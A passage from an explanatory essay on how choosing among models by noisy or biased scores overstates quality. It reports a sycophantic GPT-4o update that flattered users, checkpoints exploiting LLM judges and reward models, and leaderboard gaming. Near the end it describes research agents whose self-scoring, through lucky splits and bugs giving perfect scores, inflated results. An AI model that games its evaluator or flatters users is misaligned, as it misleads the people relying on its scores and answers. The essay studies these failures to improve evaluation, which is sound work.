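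He applied the same method to shorter training runs and to BERT, an older language model that comes in two sizes. He fine-tuned each size 1,000 times to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. The last column gives the reliability that his figures imply:

| Training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
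| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

With a reliability of 5%, the highest-scoring of 20 fully trained image classifiers would score about 0.28 points above average, but its true accuracy would be only about 0.014 points above average. Picking the best-scoring seed therefore barely improves true accuracy when training is stable and complete.

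When training is short or unstable, however, repeating it with different seeds and keeping the best result produces a better model. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT sometimes failed so badly that test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between seeds. Even a fairly small test can identify such failures.

Seeds can also matter when users' inputs differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their true accuracy on similar photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. On a test set of sketches, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, enough for a typical group of 50 networks to include two that differ by more than a point. Jordan could not explain the larger spread. A developer who expects unfamiliar inputs may find it worthwhile to compare seeds on a test that includes such inputs.

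There is much less evidence for language models that solve problems step by step. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their models with three seeds. On AMC 2023, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 13.9 points, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. If a model answers about half of 50 questions correctly, the noise in one score is already about 7 points.

Their results on the larger MATH-500 benchmark are more informative. The last checkpoints of their strongest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored about 75%, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.7 to 1.3 points depending on the training data. If models with different seeds share half of their noise variance, the noise they don't share has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on 500 questions, which alone could explain the differences between seeds. With so few seeds, though, real differences of about a point could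 easily go unnoticed.

### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters can affect quality much more than a seed does, because a badly chosen step size can stop a model from learning. A search over hyperparameters should therefore find real improvements more often than a search over seeds, at least at first. As the search continues, the best settings become harder to tell apart, and a new setting is more likely to take the lead by luck.

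Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often selecting by noisy validation scores makes the final choice worse than an earlier one. They call the setting with the lowest validation error so far the current leader, and define overtuning as its true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point. Suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final leader has 17%. The search has overtuned by 2 percentage points.

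Overtuning can't be larger than regret, because regret compares the final choice with every setting tried, including those that never led. Overtuning also differs from overstatement, because a validation score can be far too optimistic without any overtuning if each new leader is at least as good as the earlier ones.

To compare searches on different problems, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first setting. In the example, the largest improvement was 5 points and the search lost 2 of them, so relative overtuning is 0.4. A value of 1 means the search lost all of its progress. If the value is above 1, the developer would have done better to keep the first setting, and Schneider and colleagues call the overtuning severe.

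They calculated these values for searches from seven published collections, using separate test data to estimate true error. In 38.5% of the searches, no leader improved on the first setting by more than 0.001 on the scale of the score, which usually ran from 0 to 1. They left these searches out because dividing by such a small improvement would give meaningless values. Among the rest:

- about 60% had no overtuning
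- about 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement
- about 10% had severe overtuning

One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning. The 10% figure doesn't cover the excluded searches, where there was little to gain but the final setting could still have been worse than the first.

Schneider and colleagues looked for causes of overtuning in 14,400 searches of 500 random settings each. As the theory predicts, the odds of overtuning were lower with more data, about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages results over many different splits of the data, reduced the odds by nearly 40% compared with a single split. In their model, the odds roughly doubled over the first half of the search and hardly changed after that.

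Overtuning was more common and more serious for flexible methods, such as neural networks and boosted decision trees, than for a simple linear model. The models were mostly small and trained on tabular data, so the percentages may not apply to fine-tuning a language model. But a developer who chooses among many settings with only a few hundred validation examples faces the same problem.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

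Overstated scores on a public leaderboard can also affect other developers. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. It uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several unreleased models there and publish only the result they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic groups.

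Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names to see what repeated testing could do. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

Noise can explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 equally good models would score about 22 points above its true score. The models answer different users' prompts, so their scores share less noise than those of checkpoints tested on a fixed benchmark, and less of it cancels when the scores are compared.

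That figure depends on each private model getting a similar number of votes, and on the published score using the same votes that decided which model to release. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private models, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. The size of the effect is also unclear from their simulations, because they report a benefit of about 100 points for 10 models in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 models in another. They acknowledge that most of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

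If the private models really differ in quality, a company that tests many of them may release a better one as well as a luckier one. The larger model's two versions were 38 points apart, which is harder to explain by noise alone. A company that submits only one model gets neither advantage. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with weaker models on average ranked above a company with stronger ones because it could test several and publish the best.

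## What changes when the evaluator is biased

Most of the experiments so far used benchmarks with answer keys, where noise is the main problem. With reward models, LLM judges and human raters, bias that differs between candidates can also change which one scores highest.

### Bias as noise that never averages out

Suppose the evaluator's bias varies between candidates with a standard deviation of b, and is unrelated to their quality. If quality, bias and noise all follow normal distributions, the reliability formula gains one term:

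h² = s² / (s² + b² + e²)

More prompts reduce e but leave b unchanged, so reliability can never exceed s² / (s² + b²). For the 20 checkpoints, s is 1 point. If b is 2 points, reliability is about 7% with 200 prompts and can't rise above 20%. The table shows how much better than average the winner really is:

| Prompts per checkpoint | Unbiased judge | Bias varying by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
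| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Unlimited | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |

With 200 prompts, the bias hardly matters because the noise is larger. With 2,000, the developer loses about half a point to it, and further testing gains almost nothing. Even with unlimited prompts, the winner's score would overstate its quality by 3.3 points, in addition to any bias that all the candidates share.

Differences in style are one likely source of such bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes judges that favor longer answers, fluent writing and an authoritative tone, and notes that these errors are predictable and structured. In an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), an answer that says "definitely X" may score higher than a more accurate one that calls X likely and mentions an alternative. Training changes a model's style as well as its skill, so the bias can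 raise the scores of some checkpoints more than others from the same run.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares AI systems by pairwise verdicts. Its judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same cases, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. The paper also cites an analysis that found that when all twelve judges chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Each vote reflects one person's taste, so not all of that disagreement is judge error.

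### A larger test that makes a worse choice

When the evaluator's bias is unrelated to quality, scoring candidates on more prompts still improves the choice a little. More prompts can make the choice worse if the bias most favors a poor candidate.

Suppose one of the 20 checkpoints has learned a style that raises its score from the judge by 8 points. Its true pass rate is 70%, so its expected score is 78%. The judge is unbiased towards the other 19, whose true pass rates average 75% and still have a standard deviation of 1 point.

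With 200 prompts, the scores of the other 19 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3.16 points. The expected maximum of 19 draws is 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of them scores on average about 5.8 points above the mean, or 80.8%. The biased checkpoint averages 78%, which is 2.8 points lower. The gap between the two has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, from 3 points of noise in the biased checkpoint's score and 1.7 points of variation in the best of the others. The average gap is therefore 0.82 standard deviations, and the biased checkpoint wins about a fifth of the time.

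With unlimited prompts, the biased checkpoint scores exactly 78%. It loses only if another checkpoint has a true pass rate above 78%, three standard deviations above average. The probability that none of the 19 does is

0.99865¹⁹ ≈ 0.97

| Prompts per checkpoint | Chance that the biased checkpoint wins | Winner's expected true pass rate | Same, if the style earned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
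| 2,000 | 65% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Unlimited | 97% | 70.2% | 76.8% |

Testing ten times as much lowers the quality of the checkpoint the developer selects by more than 2 points. The smaller test also selects poorly, since a checkpoint picked at random would have an expected pass rate of about 74.8%. It does less harm only because noise often prevents the checkpoint favored by the judge's bias from getting the highest score.

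Anything else that reduces noise has the same effect. If the checkpoints share half of their noise variance, the biased one wins about 30% of the time with 200 prompts. A second test with the same judge would not reveal the problem, because the biased checkpoint would score about 78% on fresh prompts too. The developer needs a different evaluator, such as people who check whether the answers are right.

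### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Two of them require only selection, so they can affect a developer choosing from a finished list of models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy score leads to the optimizer's curse. A stable bias unrelated to quality has the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

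Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a proxy that was always a simplification. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are usually more helpful. That works for most checkpoints, but not for one that has learned to pad every answer. Another is a real change in the relation itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

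Tuning the KL penalty coefficient makes extremal Goodhart easy to reach. A developer who tries progressively weaker penalties is deliberately producing models that differ more and more from the starting model, so the reward model may be accurate for the first few settings and badly wrong for the last.

The other two variants occur only when someone acts on the system. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, for example when a developer notices that good models write long answers and trains a model to write longer ones. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure, for example by tuning a model to win votes on a leaderboard. Training against the same judge that is later used to choose the checkpoint combines intervention with selection.

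Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. A search for the highest value of a proxy tends to find places where the proxy is too high, and a wider search has more chances to find them. This applies to mistakes in defining the goal as well as in estimating it.

Scoring checkpoints on more prompts reduces sampling error but not the judge's bias. A developer who trusts the scores more as the noise shrinks can therefore end up relying on the judge where it is wrong.

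### What happens at very high scores

Yudkowsky's description does not specify when searching for high scores stops producing good candidates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) partly answer this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and study how the average V among candidates with U above a threshold t changes as t rises.

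The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has light tails if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls at least exponentially fast in x, as it does for a normal distribution. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution.

Two of their theorems cover this kind of selection, and both assume that error and quality are independent:

- If the probability of an error above t + 1, divided by the probability of one above t, falls to zero as t rises, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit. Quality must have a finite average and no upper bound.
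- If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and quality has much lighter tails, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to that of all candidates. Quality must again have a finite average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When errors are normally distributed, their probability falls so quickly with size that a very high score usually requires high quality as well as a large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error. Any candidate can get such an error, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

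For example, let quality have a standard deviation of 1 point. Compare a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point to a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x points with probability 1/(1 + x)². The table shows how far above average the selected candidates' true quality is:

| Share of candidates kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 6 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Top 1 in 20 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
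| Top 1 in 400 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 points | 0.02 points |

The theorems describe the limit as the threshold keeps rising, but a finite list of checkpoints reaches only part of the tail. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints is roughly like selecting the top 1 in 20, and at that level selection still helps in both columns. With heavy-tailed errors, though, increasing the list from 20 checkpoints to 400 would lose most of that benefit.

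A pass rate also can't exceed 100%, so quality and error are both bounded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution over a finite set can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they treat it as heavy-tailed in effect if it includes large enough values and fits a heavy-tailed curve. In practice, a developer with 20 checkpoints needs to know whether one or two of them might have errors much larger than the rest, like the checkpoint with the 8-point style.

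To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to random text and that one of them gave to 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. They take this as evidence that the errors also have light tails, though they measured rewards for single answers, not average scores for whole checkpoints.

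Even when errors have light tails, selection can fail if the errors depend on quality, as they seem to in practice. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of average have normal errors with a variance of 4, and the rest have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a middling candidate with a large error than from an exceptional candidate. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected candidates approaches zero as the score required for selection rises. The correct limit is one standard deviation above average, because the best middling candidates need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but either way quality stops rising.

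### Why the top score can point to the most exploited model

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model is wrong. The KL penalty is meant to limit the second effect by keeping the model's output similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues found that true performance eventually falls as the KL divergence from the initial model grows, so bias is often larger after more training or with a weaker penalty.

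A simple curve shows what this does to a choice between settings. Let x be how far a model has moved from its starting point, on an arbitrary scale. Suppose its true quality changes by 2x − x²/2 points and the judge's bias grows as x²/2. The two squared terms cancel, so the score rises by 2x points and never turns down:

| Distance from the starting model (x) | Change in true quality | Bias | Change in score |
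|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 2 | +2.0 | 2.0 | +4 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 4.5 | +6 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.0 | +8 |

A developer who chose among these five settings by score would pick the last one, which is no better than the starting model and 2 points worse than the middle setting. The judge would have looked reliable if the developer had checked it only on models near the start, because at x = 0.5 the score rises by 1 point and quality by almost 0.9.

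Beyond the middle setting, quality falls as bias grows. If c is the covariance between quality and bias, meaning how strongly they move together, and all the distributions are normal, the expected real gain from choosing the top score is

κ × (s² + c) / √(s² + b² + 2c + e²)

The number of prompts affects only e, which is in the denominator. More prompts therefore make the gain or loss larger but don't change its sign. If c is below −s², choosing the top score does harm on average, and adding prompts increases the harm.

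Suppose each point of lost quality brings 1.6 points of bias, the same ratio as for the checkpoint that lost 5 points of quality and gained 8 points of bias. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the judge scores 20 such candidates on 200 prompts, the top scorer is on average 0.4 points worse than a randomly chosen candidate. With 2,000 prompts, it is 1.0 point worse. With unlimited prompts, the judge ranks the candidates in reverse order of true quality, so the developer keeps the worst one.

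A strong penalty reduces this risk but doesn't always remove it. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the starting model stays close to zero. Such a model gives its usual answers nearly all the time, but with probability c/t (where c is now a fixed number) it gives an answer whose reward exceeds t. Those rare answers contribute at least c to the average reward however large t is, while the divergence shrinks as t grows and the model's usefulness hardly changes.

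This failure occurs only when rewards have no upper limit. With pass-or-fail grades, an answer that appears once in 1,000 prompts can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the pass rate, so a style has to affect many answers to change which checkpoint is selected.

### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Developers often check a judge by measuring how closely its scores agree with trusted ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether good agreement leads to good choices, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the dataset included a reference score for each.

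Although the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, choosing the response with the highest judge score captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts received low scores for all four responses from both the judge and the reference data, which raised the correlation without helping anyone choose among them. After Landesberg removed these differences, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties.

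These ties hid some differences that the judge could detect. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, on 7,000 pairs, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. But in a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget, direct comparisons did worse than separate scores.

The 21% figure doesn't apply directly to checkpoints, because errors on individual prompts average out over a whole test unless they consistently favor the same checkpoint. Landesberg notes that overall agreement can be a suitable check for comparing whole models.

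In the same study, adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar responses. A developer who tests a judge on a mixture of weak and strong models can overestimate it in the same way. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the developer should test the judge on models that are about equally good.

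### When more comparisons don't help

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a judge to choose among instructions for a language model. The program repeatedly picks two instructions, runs the model on the same question with each, and has the judge pick the better output. The instruction that beats the most others ranks first.

One experiment used 20 instructions for three reasoning tasks and compared the LLM judge with an ideal one that always chose the more accurate instruction. The ideal judge found the best instruction by the fourth round. The LLM judge's top-ranked instruction reached about second place in accuracy on two of the tasks, but on a geometry task it stayed between sixth and eighth regardless of the number of rounds.

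Wu and colleagues call these errors noise, but independent random errors would have averaged out, and the leading instruction would have kept improving. The plateau suggests that the judge consistently favored some of the wrong instructions. When two answers to a geometry question differed, the judge chose the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% and 85% on the other tasks. When the answers matched, it compared the quality of the reasoning, which may have given style more influence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favor the judge's preferred style.

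In the main experiment, the instruction this judge selected still raised accuracy on the geometry task to 59.8%, from 43.4% without any special instruction. Choosing by accuracy on questions with known answers gave a result 11.4 points higher. Replacing the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet increased the share of correct verdicts when answers differed from 59% to 87% and led to better instructions.

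### When separate data doesn't help

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the practice of evaluating decisions with a model learned from past data. For example, an agency might predict how likely each refugee is to find work in each city and use the predictions to decide where to send people. Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared elsewhere, so researchers often use a predictive model to estimate the benefit of the placements as well.

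A common precaution is to train one model to make the choices and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. This works if the errors are random, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail completely if both models are wrong in the same way.

Their simplest example has one setting between 0 and 1, which could be a training coefficient. Suppose quality rises steadily until the setting reaches 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. Someone fits a straight line through zero to unlimited data spread evenly over the range. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum quality. Its highest prediction is at 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum but the true quality is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so checking the first against it would not reveal the error.

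In another example, the models could represent the truth exactly, but the training method used regularization, which holds back estimates that the data don't strongly support. The regularization gave both models nearly the same bias on cases that were rare in the past data. An optimizer tends to favor such cases when the predictions for them are too high.

They also simulated the refugee problem with 43 locations, designed so that no assignment of people could raise the expected employment rate. Standard methods still estimated gains of around 60%. In that simulation, they evaluated the assignments with the original predictive model or with models trained on resampled versions of its data. The claim about fully separate data therefore rests on the constructed examples, which prove that the failure can happen but don't show how common it is.

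A benchmark with an answer key avoids this problem if its questions represent the intended use, because each checkpoint answers the questions and its score is right on average. Bastani and colleagues say that existing corrections work well for a finite list of options with unbiased estimates. A reward model or LLM judge is closer to their examples, because it is a learned model whose errors can persist on new prompts.

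### The GPT-4o update

Favorable scores outweighed people's doubts when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

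Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the existing one, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back the update despite the favorable scores, and it chose to release it.

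If users tended to approve of flattering answers, both the training reward and the A/B test were biased toward them. A larger A/B test would then have measured that approval more precisely and made the case for release look stronger. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they came from people who judged the model's behavior differently.

The account includes no scores, so the size of the bias can't be calculated. OpenAI also called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. OpenAI was deciding whether to release one update, not which of many checkpoints to keep, but the decision depended on the same kind of comparison between a new candidate and the current model. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over concerns about behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

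## Reusing the same validation set or judge many times

Developers usually keep experimenting after picking the best of 20 checkpoints. If the winner came from the run with the weakest KL penalty, the next run may use an even weaker one, and the developer will probably score its checkpoints on the same 200 prompts with the same judge. This is adaptive reuse, because earlier scores influence what the developer tries next. The calculations so far assumed that scores did not affect which candidates were tried. When they do, the error can grow much faster.

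### A fixed list and a list that grows

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a score is likely to stray from its long-run average. For one candidate scored on n items, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For K candidates, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most K times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this bound as their starting point. Setting it equal to a small probability δ gives

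ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

With 200 prompts and δ = 5%, all 20 checkpoints score within 12.9 points of their long-run averages. For 400 checkpoints, the limit is 15.6 points. These limits are larger than the expected overstatements calculated earlier because they cover every candidate at once, but they grow just as slowly, as √(log K / n).

The calculation works only if the developer fixed the candidates before seeing any scores. Otherwise the bound has to count every candidate the developer might have tried. A pass rate on 200 prompts can take 201 values, so k scores can form 201ᵏ different sequences, and each sequence could lead to a different next model. Replacing K with 201ᵏ turns the logarithm into k × ln 201. The error can then grow as √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

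### Scoring well by guessing

Blum and Hardt show that reaching this rate takes no skill. Suppose a leaderboard scores answers to 200 yes-or-no questions and keeps the right answers hidden. A participant who knows nothing about the questions can:

1. submit k lists of coin flips
2. keep the lists that score above 50%
3. submit a final list that gives, for each question, the most common answer among the lists kept

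Lists of coin flips score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Those that score above 50% average about 52.8%, so each has a 52.8% chance of being right on any one question. That advantage is tiny, but the lists' errors are independent, so a majority vote amplifies it. If the participant submits 200 lists, about 100 score above 50%, and the majority vote of those lists is right on about 71% of the questions.

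| Lists submitted (k) | Best single list | Majority of the lists kept | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 57% | 50% |
| 200 | 60% | 71% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 96% | 50% |

The second column shows the ordinary optimizer's curse, which barely rises after the first few lists. The third column grows much faster, although only the final submission depends on earlier scores. When k is well below n, the majority vote's score exceeds 50% by about 0.225 × √(k/n).

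Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this attack unless the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works whenever the rounding error is below about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for a leaderboard with 4,000 items. Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, rounded its public scores to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

Ordinary development practice can raise a held-out score without improving the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes for predicting a yes-or-no label. All the attributes and labels were random, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new examples. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same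 direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set. The combined model scored over 63% on the held-out examples. Checking each attribute on held-out examples was sensible, but the analyst then used the same examples for the final score. A developer who tests many sources of training data one at a time, then combines those that raised the score, runs the same risk.

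### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the developer and the held-out data. For each model, it works as follows:

1. It compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
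3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out item, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues proved that a developer who sees only these answers is very unlikely to produce a model that fits the quirks of the held-out items. For m queries and a tolerance of τ, the number of items needed for a fixed list of queries grows as (ln m)/τ². Here, that number is multiplied by a factor that grows roughly as √B when the budget B is large. Queries that pass the check add very little to the number of items needed, so the developer can ask an enormous number of them as long as few fail.

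In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly predictive, the analyst still found a good model. With their threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy could be off by about that much.

The proof requires far more data than the simulation used. For 400 fixed candidates, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 480 items. With the same figures and a budget of only one failure, the Thresholdout theorem requires about 1.6 million. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, but a developer who picks smaller ones has no formal guarantee.

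Fine-tuned models often do much better on their training examples than on new ones, so nearly every checkpoint could fail Thresholdout's check and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate can replace the training average. A developer could use the average on the ordinary selection set instead, and use Thresholdout to protect a second set. That would show when the selection set had become misleading, but wouldn't help rank checkpoints that differ by a point.

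### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, protects only the best score so far:

1. The leaderboard stores the best score.
2. If a new model beats it by more than a fixed margin, η, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can rise by η only about 1/η times. Anyone who knows when those improvements came, and what the new scores were, can reconstruct everything the developer saw. The logarithm of the number of possible records is therefore about (1/η) × ln(k/η), where it was k × ln 201 before. A smaller margin gives more precise scores but allows more records. With the best compromise, the error is at most of order

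(log k / n)^(1/3)

The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but the cube root makes the guarantee weak for tests of realistic size. With 5,000 items and 400 submissions, the theorem limits the error to about 20 points, compared with 3 points for 400 models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the models are fixed in advance.

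The Ladder does better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, publishing a new score only if the improvement is larger than its standard error. Against an attack with random lists, the Ladder's error stayed about as small as that of the luckiest single list, because each new best score makes the next one harder to reach. When they reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, hiding the small improvements moved none of the top ten by more than two places.

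Participants can still get around the method. *The Ladder*'s guarantee covers one sequence of submissions, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a person opens. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses the published best score, and proposes publishing an estimate from resampled data instead. A developer working alone has no reason to cheat and can apply the rule with a script that prints a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

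Many developers may already do something similar. Blum and Hardt suggest that people effectively follow the Ladder when they use held-out data only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best. This could explain why reuse often does less harm than the worst case allows.

### What happened to much-reused benchmarks

For years, researchers had used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to choose models. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new images for a broad range of models.

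The pattern of that drop did not fit overfitting. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost less than the older ones. The group's follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added a new test set for ImageNet and found that the models kept almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The group concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had not caused the drop.

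Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle splits each test set at random, shows participants their scores on one part (the public scores), and uses the other part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In nearly all of these, the public and final scores were close, and among the top tenth of submissions the typical effect of any overfitting was below 1 percentage point.

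The exceptions had unusual test sets. One had a public set of 90 items, another drew its roughly 4,000 items from seven people, and a third had not split its data randomly. Roelofs and colleagues also found that gaps between the two scores were larger than chance would predict in most of the competitions they examined in detail, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but large test sets kept it small. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and final scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

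Deliberately tuning for a higher public score can still mislead a participant. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect Higgs bosons in which Lubos Motl's team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

This record is less reassuring for a developer with 200 prompts. CIFAR-10's test set is 50 times larger, so the random errors in its scores are about a seventh as large.

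### Agents that run their own experiments

AI agents that write, run and revise training code can reuse a validation set many more times than people do. Earlier agents often got worse when they ran for longer, and researchers blamed overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on 30 Kaggle competitions. It ranked each agent's final model against the human entries, so a percentile of 70 means the model beat about 70% of them.

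When agents scored their own models and could change how they split the data, their average percentile fell from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. After Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the split, hid the answers and had a separate program calculate the scores, the average was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Choosing the final model on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data. They concluded that inconsistent scoring, including lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, had caused the earlier decline. They added that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

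Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, measured how much information about the validation data ends up in an agent's final strategy. Their agents, all based on Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks: predicting incomes, classifying synthetic gene data, recognizing sentiment, classifying images on two benchmarks, generating images, modeling language and training a reward model. On each task, an "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred versions of its training code and saw each model's validation score. The researchers also scored every new best model, which they call an improvement checkpoint, on held-out data the explorer never saw.

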